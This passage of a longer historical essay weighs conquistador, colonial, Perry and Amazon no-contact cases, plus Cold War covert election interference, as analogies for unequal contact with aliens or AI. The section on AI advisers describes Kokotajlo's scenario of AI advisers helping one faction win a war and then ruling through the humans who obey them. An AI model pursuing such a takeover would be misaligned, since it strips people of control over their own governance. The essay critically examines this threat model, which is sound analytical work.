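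According to Not Even Past, Restall goes further and denies that Moctezuma was ever a prisoner. Grunberg replies that many witness accounts in the archives contradict this. Townsend's date fits those accounts and explains why Cortés's story is so odd. Cortés therefore probably did rule through a captive, but for weeks rather than months.

Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and took over his men. Meanwhile the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred dancers at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma called on the warriors to stop fighting, but they would not. The Spaniards had used up his authority, and a captive ruler was useful to them only while people obeyed him. He died during the uprising, and historians still disagree about who or what killed him. When the Spaniards fled along the causeways at night, between 400 and 600 of them died, along with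 at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

### The siege of Tenochtitlan

The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox, which the Spaniards had brought, spread through central Mexico in 1520. By April 1521, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards: 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or early guns, and some 700 foot soldiers.

Most of the attackers in the final siege of Tenochtitlán were Nahuas (speakers of Nahuatl), and many had recently been subjects of the Aztecs. Restall says in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that less than 1 per cent of the attackers were Spaniards. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, puts the number of allies at between 80,000 and 200,000. With 904 Spaniards, the Spanish share would be between 1.1 and 0.5 per cent, so Restall's figure holds except at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

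These allies could leave when they liked. At the end of June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of Nahua attackers went home, then came back in July. Restall connects their return with the state of the defenders, whom hunger and disease had forced back into one district. Townsend notes that, in Cortés's account, towns returned to his side just after messengers brought powder and crossbows from a newly arrived ship. On either explanation, the allies were judging who would win. The city surrendered on 13 August.

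Townsend argues against treating the Spaniards as almost incidental, as histories that stress the allies' numbers can do. Steel armour stopped most arrows, and a few horsemen could scatter a much larger force. Shipbuilders made Cortés boats that let him control the lake around the city. Above all, ships kept arriving from overseas, seven in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521, each with men or supplies. Townsend thinks that the Spaniards would have starved or been crushed without their allies, but that the allies stayed because they had seen what Spanish weapons could do and knew that more were coming.

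The victory did not give Spain control of Mexico. Restall says two of the allied cities, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, were better placed than Spain to dominate the region, and that campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. Nahuas still outnumbered Spaniards in the invading armies. In 1560 the rulers of Huejotzingo, another allied city, reminded the Spanish king that they had helped to conquer places as far away as Guatemala. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. Joining the Spaniards had been a reasonable choice, but the allies had misjudged what kind of empire they were helping to build.

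### Whether the Aztecs thought Cortés was a god

Most modern historians reject the popular story that the Aztecs mistook Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east that year, and were too awed to resist. Some writers on extraterrestrial contact repeat the story, perhaps because it suggests that people would worship any visitors with impressive enough machines. A reader also raised it in the online discussion of Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and another reader corrected it.

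Cortés never wrote that anyone had taken him for a god. Townsend traces the claim in print to a 1552 work by Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, who had never been to the Americas. The full story about Quetzalcoatl appeared only in the 1560s, in a history compiled by a Spanish friar and his Nahua students. In that history, people also take an explorer who landed in 1518 for Quetzalcoatl, which undermines the idea that Cortés was mistaken for the god because of the year he arrived. Cholula was the only city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was a leading god, and it was also the only one to organise an attack on Cortés on his way to the capital.

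The Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a dangerous spirit, or a person playing a god in a ceremony. Cortés seems to have understood this. He once sent some local allies an old musketeer with a scarred face, a lame leg and one blind eye to act as their *teotl*. The man marched through the forest firing into the air. The allies could have taken him for a fearsome sorcerer as easily as for a god.

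Townsend also suggests why Nahuas might have told the story themselves. The friar's students came from noble and priestly families, whom others could blame for failing to foresee the invasion. If their elders had known a prophecy and been paralysed by it, the defeat was easier to explain.

The story has defenders. Grunberg thinks that many Aztecs did at first believe the Spaniards were divine, that this weakened their resistance, and that Cortés encouraged the belief with displays of horses and cannon. In *Romancing the Scribe*, a review of a later book by Townsend, Carrasco complains that the book leaves too little room for religion in Aztec politics. But even Grunberg thinks the belief faded once the Aztecs had the Spaniards in their capital, so it can't explain the siege. By then the defenders were steering canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire and making extra-long spears to use against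 horsemen. When they captured a cannon they couldn't fire, they sank it in the lake so the Spaniards couldn't recover it.

### A hostage in Peru

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men, after two earlier voyages down the coast. Conditions on the second were so bad that many of his men wanted to go home, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Spanish Conquest of Peru, 1532*.

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but Pizarro arrived at a good time to attack it. An epidemic had killed its emperor, Huayna Capac, a few years before, and two of his sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, had then fought a civil war. Atahualpa had just won and was resting near the town of Cajamarca with an army of 80,000, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*. Pizarro said he came in peace and asked for a meeting. On 16 November the Spaniards ambushed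 Atahualpa in the town square, massacred his guards and took him alive, as Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes. Kokotajlo suggests that the rest of the army held back partly because an attack might have got the emperor killed.

Atahualpa paid a huge ransom, but the Spaniards executed him anyway, according to EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru*. Like the town in Fearon's model, he had no way to make the stronger side keep a bargain.

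The ambush took an afternoon and gave the Spaniards a hostage, but they needed decades of alliances and fighting to turn that into an empire. Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a new emperor, Manco Inca, until Manco escaped and raised a rebellion. In 1536 Manco besieged Cuzco with more than 100,000 soldiers. According to TheCollector's *The Inca Empire*, 196 Spaniards and 500 local allies held out inside. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. The Spaniards also fought a civil war, and they did not complete their control until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

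### Albuquerque's ports

Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, had a narrower aim. He and the king of Portugal planned in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled the region's sea trade and shut out their rivals. He usually had about a thousand soldiers and relied heavily on allies he found by exploiting local quarrels. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

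Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed in 1513 and left the entrance to the Red Sea open to other traders, so Kokotajlo is too generous in describing the plan as complete by that year. Albuquerque did capture Goa and Malacca, which was remarkable for a commander from a small and distant kingdom.

Albuquerque's ships explain much of his success. Portuguese warships carried effective guns and could usually defeat any other ships in those waters. In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans gained control of the sea largely by default, because Asian rulers whose power rested on land cared little about naval war. On land, Europeans generally deferred to strong Asian states (New York Journal of Books). Albuquerque succeeded partly because the region's strongest rulers were not trying very hard to keep what he wanted.

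### How much disease explains

Kokotajlo's essay credits the conquistadors with somewhat better technology and better strategy and diplomacy. Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox killed 40 per cent of Mexico's population in a year, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*, and in parts of Peru epidemics killed between 65 and 90 per cent. Critics also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

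Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by nine-tenths, they would still have been vastly stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. The critics answered that a society can lose far more than nine-tenths of its power when nine-tenths of its people die, because nobody is left to give orders or harvest crops. Kokotajlo partly conceded the point and added a caveat limiting the essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct.

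One of those histories was apparently William Prescott's, written in the 1840s, long before the research on Nahuatl sources that Townsend draws on. The order of events also supports the critics more than Kokotajlo allows. Before smallpox reached central Mexico, Cortés had used diplomacy and fear to win the alliance with Tlaxcala and enter the capital. But he had also lost the capital and hundreds of his men, and he made his lasting gains only after the epidemic. In Peru, disease had killed the emperor and helped cause the civil war before Pizarro arrived.

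Some facts support Kokotajlo. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, so Townsend does not think it decided the war. Albuquerque had no help from an epidemic, but he was the only one of the three who didn't try to conquer an empire. The caveat therefore still seems right for the Americas. It may not weaken the essay's conclusion much, because civil wars and rebellions are common even without epidemics.

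### From conquistadors to AI advisers

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A small force wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next fight. He was arguing against the belief that an AI that started with few resources could take over only if it had almost god-like technology.

Growth of this kind can be very fast. Suppose a force can beat any army up to four times its size, and half of each beaten army then joins it. A force of 500 beats 2,000 and becomes 1,500. If it keeps beating armies four times its size, it numbers 121,500 after five victories. This calculation ignores casualties and assumes that recruits fight as well as the original soldiers and never leave, whereas Cortés's allies left, at least for a few weeks, after one bad defeat.

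On this basis, Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers, instead of a war between humans and robots. The group with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to control those who don't. The AI would need only about as large an advantage in cunning or experience as Cortés had over his opponents, not the ability to persuade anyone of anything. In the slower scenarios, AI also gains power through human institutions, but here the humans are fighting each other and have an urgent reason to take its advice.

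The weakest part of the comparison is the claim that the conquistadors succeeded more or less without support from home. Grunberg counts about 2,100 conquistadors who landed in Mexico by the fall of Tenochtitlan. If nearly 600 of them came with Cortés, about seven in ten came with other expeditions. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico, and he takes this as a sign that strategy and diplomacy mattered too. But those warriors would also have had no ships bringing more horses and gunpowder, so the thought experiment can't separate the effects of strategy and diplomacy from the effects of supplies. An AI without outside support would also lack reinforcements and supplies, unless it could get more computers or run more copies of itself.

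Scholars also disagree about how large the Spaniards' technological lead was. Kokotajlo calls it modest, and points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Townsend thinks the gap was so wide that some European expedition was bound to defeat the Aztecs eventually. If she is right, we can learn little from the conquest of Mexico about what a party with only a small lead could do.

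The alliance with Tlaxcala supports the comparison better. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Spaniards, watched them closely and had good reasons to help them. They still misjudged what would follow, because they expected a new power to behave like the powers they knew. People who accepted an AI's help against a rival could make a similar mistake without being careless or gullible.

### The expeditions that failed

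The conquests by Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque show that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society, and Kokotajlo concludes only that this is "occasionally possible". They don't show how often such attempts succeed, because he chose them for their success. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that he predicted a third case before he looked for one and found Albuquerque. But a search for successful conquerors will tend to find them, and the cases aren't independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

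When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If Cortés and Pizarro are counted as the successes, between one in four and one in seven parties would have succeeded. The guess is too rough to rely on, but it makes conquest seem a much less normal result of landing with steel and horses.

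Some of the failures are well documented. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto died on the Mississippi in 1542, and his surviving men left without founding a colony, though Townsend lists him among the Europeans who won against large numbers. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their land independent into the nineteenth century. In the 1690s, Spaniards and companies of Maya allies were still fighting for part of what is now northern Guatemala.

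In these places the Spaniards could not seize one ruler whom millions of people obeyed, or turn the resentful subjects of a single empire against its capital. This suggests that the way the empires were organised made them easier to take over, although the pattern was picked out in hindsight from a handful of cases. Some later Spaniards took the fall of Tenochtitlan to mean that a few soldiers could conquer an empire. In 1603 the commander Luis Pérez Dasmariñas faced an uprising by Chinese residents of Manila and told his hesitating troops that 25 soldiers were enough for all of China. He attacked a larger force on unfamiliar ground, and its fighters broke his legs and beat him down (Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*).

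## Unequal contact that did not begin with conquest

When British rule in India ended in 1947, Indian princes still governed about two-fifths of the country. They had courts and sometimes armies, but for more than a century they had not been free to make alliances or start wars, and most had lost that freedom through treaties. Britain's hold over the princes is one of several kinds of unequal contact that looked quite unlike the campaigns in Mexico and Peru. Many of these relationships still rested on a threat of force, and some ended in annexation.

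### Princes who paid for their own garrison

The East India Company was a London trading company with a royal charter and its own army. From the 1760s it sent officials called Residents to live at the courts of Indian rulers. Under Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, it pressed many of these rulers into *subsidiary alliances*. A ruler who feared a neighbour would accept a force of Company troops, mostly Indian soldiers under British officers, and agree to pay for them. The ruler also promised not to negotiate with other states or hire other Europeans without the Company's consent. The Resident carried messages between the two governments and often gained a say in who became a minister.

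The Nizam of Hyderabad signed such a treaty in 1798, three years after losing a war to the Marathas, his neighbours to the west. He dismissed the French officers who had trained his best troops, and Company soldiers disarmed those troops. In 1800 he agreed to give the Company several districts permanently, instead of cash, to pay for an army he didn't command. He had received those districts as his share of the Company's victories over Mysore.

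The prince paid for the garrison, an expense that normally falls on a conqueror. The same troops that protected him from his neighbours also made it dangerous for him to disobey the Company. He could see most of this, since he had read the treaty and the Resident lived in his capital, but it was harder to foresee how the terms would work over fifty years.

In Awadh, a large state in northern India, these alliances worked very badly. The Company had defeated its ruler in 1764, and afterwards charged him and his successors for troops. The charges rose, and in 1801 the Company took about half of the state's territory in place of payment. In 1856 it annexed the rest, saying that the king governed badly. Thomas Munro, one of the Company's own officials, had warned in 1817 that such alliances encouraged bad government, because a ruler with foreign troops to protect him had less reason to fear his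 subjects. If Munro was right, the Company helped cause the bad government that it later used to justify annexation. Hyderabad, by contrast, kept its Nizam until independent India annexed it in 1948.

Rulers had sensible reasons to sign, much as the Tlaxcalans did to join Cortés. A hostile neighbour was an immediate danger, and the Company's terms left them on the throne. But they also knew that the Company had beaten Bengal and Mysore. The Residents could govern by advice largely because the Company had already won wars elsewhere.

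### Control through trade and debt

John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953) that historians miss much of the British Empire if they measure it only by the land it governed. In their account, Victorian governments mainly wanted open markets and safe trade routes. Where local leaders would cooperate, Britain could secure these through merchants, loans and an occasional visit from the navy. It annexed territory mostly where these methods failed. Historians call such control over a country that keeps its own government *informal empire*.

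The historian D. C. M. Platt objected that British governments of the period usually refused to help merchants and bondholders who got into trouble abroad. A country that sells its beef to Britain and borrows in London may simply be doing business. To decide whether it is also part of an empire, we need to know whether its government could have refused British requests, and what the consequences of refusing would have been.

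Egypt after 1876 is a clear case. Ismail, who ruled as khedive under the Ottoman sultan, borrowed from European lenders to build railways, canals and palaces. Between 1863 and 1876 the debt grew from about £3 million to about £90 million. In 1875 he sold his shares in the Suez Canal Company to the British government for £4 million, and the next year he stopped paying his creditors. He accepted a debt commission, the Caisse de la Dette Publique, under pressure from them. Its European members received the revenue from certain provinces and taxes directly and passed it to the bondholders. A British and a French controller supervised the rest of the budget.

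Each refusal then had worse consequences for Ismail than the last. In 1878 he had to accept an Englishman as finance minister and a Frenchman as minister of public works. He dismissed them in 1879, and within months the European powers had persuaded the sultan to depose him. His son gave the creditors what they wanted, and roughly half of the state's revenue went to the debt. When Egyptian army officers led a movement against foreign control, a British fleet bombarded Alexandria, and in September 1882 a British army defeated the officers and occupied the country. Historians still argue about whether Britain invaded mainly for the bondholders or for the canal.

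Even then Britain left the khedive on his throne. For the next three decades a British consul-general gave "advice" that Egyptian ministers had to follow, and Britain declared a formal protectorate only in 1914. Ministers knew Britain was in charge, but a farmer still paid his taxes to an Egyptian collector and might not have known how much of the money went to Paris and London.

A trading post could also become a colony before the government at home had approved it. In *Contact Considerations*, a chapter in a NASA volume, the anthropologist Douglas Raybeck (2014) describes how Stamford Raffles of the East India Company began building a port at Singapore while his request for permission was still at sea. Britain refused because it didn't want to offend the Dutch. But the port was already profitable and had 10,000 inhabitants within a year, and Britain eventually kept it.

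Raybeck leaves out the Malay side of the story. Raffles needed an intermediary with a plausible claim to rule, and he found one in a family dispute over the Johor throne. The reigning sultan was under Dutch influence, so in 1819 Raffles recognised the sultan's elder brother, Hussein, as the rightful ruler and paid him a yearly allowance for permission to stay. In 1824 Hussein and the local chief signed the whole island over to the Company.

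Raybeck is interested in the slow post because messages between stars would be even slower. He infers that an ETI would probably send a robot probe that could judge whom it had met and trade without waiting for instructions. Its makers might then reject, years later, the deals it had made with the people it met.

### Perry's demand

In 1852 the US president, Millard Fillmore, sent Commodore Matthew Perry to open Japanese ports to American trade. For more than two centuries Japan had restricted European trade to Nagasaki, where the Dutch kept a post. The retired American diplomat Michaud offers Perry's mission as a model for meeting a civilisation only about a century ahead of ours.

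Perry reached the entrance to Edo Bay, near modern Tokyo, on 8 July 1853 with four ships. Officials told him to go to Nagasaki, but he refused. He drove off the Japanese guard boats, would not meet anyone of low rank, and threatened to land with an armed force and deliver the president's letter himself. He had blank charges fired from the squadron's 73 guns and sent one ship closer to the capital. The Japanese fired old cannon and stretched screens in front of their forts to suggest hidden strength, but the Americans saw through a telescope that some forts were unfinished.

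The Japanese accepted the letter at a formal ceremony on the beach, and Perry sailed away. He came back in February 1854 with ten ships and 1,600 men. After a month of negotiation the two sides signed a treaty, and nobody had died in the confrontation.

Perry made a direct demand, backed it with a threat, and succeeded. In Fearon's model, demands lead to war when the stronger side misjudges how much the other will give up. Perry first demanded only that the Japanese accept a letter, which even a stubborn government could do, and then gave them seven months to consider the rest. They could also judge the threat, because they knew what British warships had done to China about ten years earlier.

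Michaud says the Americans got their way without violence. A reader of the essay replied that sailing a fleet into another country's waters and threatening war is itself violence. As in the first half of the conquest model, the stronger party arrived openly and said what it wanted, so the mission isn't an example of subtlety. But it does show that such a demand need not lead to conquest.

The later effects were far larger than anything Perry had asked for, and no American had planned them. Perry believed he was dealing with the emperor's representatives, but Japan's actual ruler was the shogun, a military overlord. The 1854 treaty opened only two ports, but another in 1858 limited Japan's power to set tariffs and exempted Americans in Japan from its courts. These concessions discredited the shogun, and in 1868 samurai overthrew his government in the emperor's name. The new leaders built Western-style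 industry and armed forces. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

### Five responses to Western newcomers

Raybeck compares how five societies responded to Europeans and Americans, and ends each case with a lesson for people who might one day meet an extraterrestrial intelligence.

| Society | Response, in Raybeck's account | Raybeck's lesson | Where force came in |
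|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs | Their ruler took Cortés for a god and let him into the capital | Judge newcomers accurately, and don't let them exploit existing divisions | Cortés and his allies took the capital after a siege |
| Japanese | They expelled most Europeans by 1639, then copied Western methods after Perry's visits | A society used to borrowing from others can adapt to a shock | Perry's threat opened the ports without a battle |
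| Chinese | They saw Europeans as barbarians with nothing useful to sell | Refusing to treat newcomers as equals, and overlooking the threat in their technology, does lasting damage | The British navy imposed the treaty of 1842 |
| Iroquois | They took guns and tools, rejected missionaries, and played Britain and France off against each other | Openness and flexibility help at first, but may not be enough | American troops attacked their villages during the Revolutionary War |
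| Māori | They bought guns, fortified their villages and beat back British troops | Forceful resistance to clear injustice can eventually benefit the weaker side | Disease, technology and organisation finally overwhelmed them |

Force, or a credible threat of it, settled the outcome in every row of the table, and the lessons are mostly about how well a society did before that point. The Aztec lesson also rests partly on the Quetzalcoatl story, which most modern historians reject, but the half about divisions doesn't depend on that story.

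The contrast between China and Japan is more useful, though hard to interpret. China already restricted European merchant ships to the port of Canton in 1793, when the Qianlong emperor refused to allow wider trade on the grounds that the West had nothing China needed. In 1839 the Chinese authorities destroyed opium that foreigners were smuggling through Canton. Britain went to war, took Hong Kong, and forced China to open several more ports, where Westerners answered only to their own consuls. Raybeck attributes Japan's better result partly to its long habit of borrowing from China, and partly to its social structure. Younger sons inherited no land and were available for industry, while merchants were waiting for freedom to expand. But Japan's rulers also had China's earlier defeat as a warning, and the Americans wanted less from Japan than Britain wanted from China.

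The Iroquois did well for as long as France and Britain both wanted their help, because they could turn to one if the other offered too little. When France lost its North American territory in 1763, the Iroquois lost most of their bargaining power. They were skilled diplomats, but their success had depended on a rivalry they didn't control.

Raybeck's account of the Māori is the most hopeful and needs the most correction. He treats the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi as a negotiated settlement that followed the fighting, but the main wars came afterwards, between 1845 and 1872. The treaty's English text gave the British Crown sovereignty, while the Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, used a word closer to "government" and promised that the chiefs would keep full authority over their lands. Raybeck is right that the government eventually paid compensation in land and money, but the largest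 settlement he mentions came in 2008.

Raybeck concludes from these cases that centralised societies are better placed to bargain with an ETI, and that human divisions would probably cause more trouble than the visitors would. The second conclusion is plausible, but his cases don't support the first very well. He describes China as centralised too, and it did badly. In Peru, centralisation let Pizarro paralyse an army by capturing one man.

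### Ideas that crossed without their authors

Most researchers expect first contact to come by radio, and if it does, fleets and treaties may be the wrong comparison. *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication*, the NASA volume that contains Raybeck's chapter, reports a recommendation that NASA focus on how ideas pass within and between cultures rather than on physical encounters. In *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence*, the psychologist Albert Harrison (2015) describes an "information diffusion model" of this kind. One of its examples is the spread of Arabic numerals to Europe, and Harrison suggests that the full effect of a message from an ETI might likewise take centuries to appear.

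Ptolemy wrote his great treatise on astronomy in Alexandria in the second century. Scholars in Baghdad translated it into Arabic in the ninth, and Gerard of Cremona translated an Arabic version into Latin in Toledo in the twelfth, about a thousand years after Ptolemy's death. Readers along the way also challenged the book. Ibn al-Haytham, who worked in Cairo, wrote a treatise of objections to Ptolemy. Europeans were slow to accept Hindu-Arabic numerals as well, and in 1299 the money-changers' guild of Florence forbade its members to use them in their account books.

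The people who received these ideas could see everything that reached them. They paid for the translations themselves, kept what was useful and lost nothing they valued. But the case gives only limited support to the argument about contact. Ptolemy neither wanted nor got anything from Baghdad, so no stronger party was pursuing a goal. The caliphs who ruled Baghdad were also not weak in any ordinary sense. A living sender who chose what to transmit and what to omit would be closer to the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, and the history of Greek science provides no evidence about how contact with such a sender would go.

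### Visitors who came to observe

The Royal Society in London initiated James Cook's 1768 voyage so that he could watch from Tahiti as Venus crossed the sun. It forbade him to take part in any colonial activity, but the Crown also ordered him to map and claim as much territory as he could on the way home. Shorter, TallBear and Lempert (2023), in *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide*, say that Cook's actions set off the colonisation of much of the Pacific, including the violent conquests of Australia and New Zealand.

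Vinding and Lane both suggested that visitors might come to Earth for knowledge and so leave it undisturbed. Cook did come for knowledge, but he also had a second set of orders from somebody else, and the people who met him had no way to find that out. Even an observer without such orders produces maps that other people can use. Shorter and colleagues therefore treat contact as a long process that starts with planning and already includes listening for alien signals.

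### Leaving isolated peoples alone

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to win over isolated peoples in the Amazon by leaving machetes, pots and other gifts near their paths. They used no threats, but the results were often catastrophic. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, says in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. After outsiders first contacted the Matis in the 1970s, influenza and other diseases almost wiped them out. One survivor listed her dead relatives and said that "all we got in return were a few machetes", according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025).

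Since 1987 Brazil's rule has been to protect isolated Indigenous peoples from a distance. Rossini (2026) notes in *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* that some people still argue for contact. The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in 2015 that accidental contact is likely anyway, and that planned contact with doctors present would be safer.

Brazil's Indigenous agency, Funai, monitors isolated peoples by satellite and sends expeditions that look for traces of them without approaching. It also restricts entry to their land and sets up health barriers around it, but runs no aid projects inside. Its latest count is 115 records of isolated peoples, as Oliveira (2026) reported on 5 December in *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*. The state has confirmed 29 of them and is still studying the other 86. Survival International counts 124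 groups in Brazil, probably because it uses a different standard of evidence, and at least 196 across ten countries worldwide.

These people know about outsiders and avoid them, unlike the animals in Ball's perfect zoo, who don't know they have keepers. Some block their paths with crossed spears. The anthropologist Glenn Shepard told Oliveira that some groups have been hiding since the rubber boom around 1900, when rubber barons enslaved and killed people across the Amazon. So the isolation is largely the weaker side's choice, and the Brazilian state has agreed to respect it.

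The state's restraint doesn't bind anyone else. Survival International reports that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the world's uncontacted groups, mining more than 40 per cent, and drug gangs more than 30 per cent, while missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six. It also warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he didn't have enough information to endorse that forecast.

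Legal protection can also be very slow. Officials finished marking the boundary of the isolated Kawahiva people's land in 2026, more than 27 years after confirming that the group existed, and in August the territory still needed the president's signature (Levi, 2026, in *Vitória*).

On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá people walked up to a Funai post in the Brazilian state of Maranhão. Villagers from another people, the Guajajara, gave them food, and they went back into the forest. *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) reports that the government had set up a crisis room by the next day. Nobody knows for certain why the Awá came. *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (Observador, 2026) suggested that they might have been calling for help. Sarah Schenker of Survival International called the contact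 alarming and connected it with the state of the forest, where logging leaves the ground drier and more likely to burn, and fires kill or drive off the game. *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (Oropeza, 2026) also describes three Awá who had earlier fled the sound of chainsaws and joined a settled village because loggers had surrounded them.

Writers on the zoo hypothesis worry that a single civilisation could break the rule against contact. In Brazil, those who break such a rule come from the same country as those who enforce it. Loggers can deprive the Awá of their food supply without ever meeting them, and a government that wants to leave the Awá alone must then decide whether doing nothing is still safer.

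### Denning's objection

Kathryn Denning, who studies how people use human history to reason about aliens, points out in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006) that most histories are contested. She adds that scientists who write about extraterrestrial intelligence tend to rely on a single analogy, whereas scholars of human societies would compare many cultures. Anthropologists rarely treat one situation as a prediction of another, though they might say that one event could lead to a second if many conditions held. As an example of unchecked inference, Denning cites the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds. From clouds he inferred rain, then plants and animals, and eventually inhabitants who built houses, fought wars and studied astronomy.

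Denning (2010) asks in *The History of Contact on Earth* whether cases such as the Aztecs and the Spanish are data about contact or only illustrations that make an argument more persuasive. Harrison adds that standard histories often flatter leaders, play down atrocities, and leave out allies and lucky breaks.

Much of this also applies to the cases here. A table of treaties and translations would be as easy to compile as Hickman and Boatright's table of disasters, and just as poor a guide to what usually happens.

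The parties were also all human. The Nizam and the Company's officials could strike a bargain because each understood what the other feared. Egypt's creditors knew what a khedive would do to keep his throne. Raybeck expects any intelligent being to appreciate reciprocity, which he calls the most fundamental principle of human interaction, but the evidence for the principle comes from humans. An ETI might have no notion of a debt or a promise, or might understand both but see no reason to honour them in its dealings with us.

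The objection does not show that unequal contact *must* begin with conquest. A single clear exception refutes that claim, and the facts of the two cases here are not in dispute, though historians can disagree about the motives involved. Perry left with a treaty and Japan stayed independent. The Nizams kept their throne for 150 years after they gave up control of their foreign policy.

But these exceptions can't be used to estimate how likely unequal contact is to begin without conquest. Even for humans, that would require something like a random sample of unequal contacts, with agreed rules for what counts as one, and these cases are nothing like that. An estimate for contact with non-humans would require far more.

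The cases also offer little evidence that indirect methods replace force. The Company's treaties depended on its military victories, and Perry depended on his guns. Awadh and Singapore became British territory. In Egypt, foreign officials had been collecting revenue for six years when the British army landed, so people who watched only for an invasion would not have noticed the loss of their independence until its last stage.

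## The record of covert interference in other countries' politics

Between 1946 and 2000, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to sway about one in nine of the world's competitive national elections. On election day, voters didn't know about nearly two-thirds of these attempts. The argument about contact stresses covert political influence more than any other alternative to conquest. These two governments practised it often enough, and left enough records, for political scientists to count the cases.

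### Counting interventions in elections

The political scientist Dov Levin made the count in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016). He included an act only if a government meant it to help or hurt one side and risked something significant by it, such as money or good relations. Praising a candidate or posing for photographs with one didn't qualify. He examined 937 competitive elections and found 117 interventions in 60 countries, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. He classed 75 as covert, meaning that ordinary voters didn't know about the help or didn't know it was connected to the election.

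Levin found the secret cases in US congressional investigations, declassified documents, memoirs of former spies, and the notes of Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist who spent 12 years summarising secret files and then smuggled the summaries to the West. Levin left out many public accusations because the evidence for them was poor. The two powers backed opposing sides in only seven elections, although officials often defend such operations by saying that the other side was interfering too.

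The same two governments carried out 53 military interventions with at least 500 soldiers in those years. Secret meddling in elections was therefore more common than open force, although a payment to a party is a much smaller act than an invasion. Both governments also had a particular reason to avoid open force, because each faced a rival with nuclear weapons.

### Money, organisers, forgeries and threats

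Secret foreign money pays for a party's staff, transport and advertising. The United States secretly gave millions of dollars to a Thai party before the 1969 parliamentary election. Foreign organisers supply skills that a campaign lacks, as American campaign experts did when they flew secretly to Russia in 1996 to help Boris Yeltsin. Forged or leaked documents damage opponents, and they work best when voters think a local journalist found them.

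Some methods were stranger. Before Chile's 1964 election, the United States arranged for frozen meat to be smuggled into the country to ease a severe shortage. In the Philippines in 1953, American agents drugged a candidate just before a major press conference.

Threats and promises of aid usually have to be public, because voters can't respond to what they haven't heard. In October 2025 President Trump, whose government had offered Argentina $20 billion in support, said the United States would not be generous if President Milei's side lost that month's legislative elections. Milei's party won, though nobody knows how many votes the threat changed. An interview with Levin by the Ralph Bunche Institute discusses this tactic under the name "vote with us, or else". The tactic is much closer to a direct demand than a secret payment is, though it falls short of one because no force backs it.

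### How many votes an intervention moves

Levin, in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, used data from 698 elections in 121 countries to estimate how much a great power's help adds to a party's vote. Levin used a statistical model to predict the governing party's share from its previous result, economic growth, the number of parties and several other factors. On average, parties with a great power's help did about 3.2 percentage points better than the model predicted, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way.

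In a two-candidate race, each point one candidate gains is lost by the other, so a shift of 3.2 points changes the gap between them by 6.4. A candidate heading for defeat by 48 to 52 would instead win by about 51 to 49. The table applies Levin's estimates to the 14 US presidential elections from 1960 to 2012.

| Type of intervention | Average shift | Largest margin it would overturn | US elections with a smaller national margin |
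|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 2.3 points | 4.6 points | 6 of 14 |
| All types | 3.2 points | 6.4 points | 7 of 14 |
| Overt | 5.4 points | 10.8 points | 11 of 14 |

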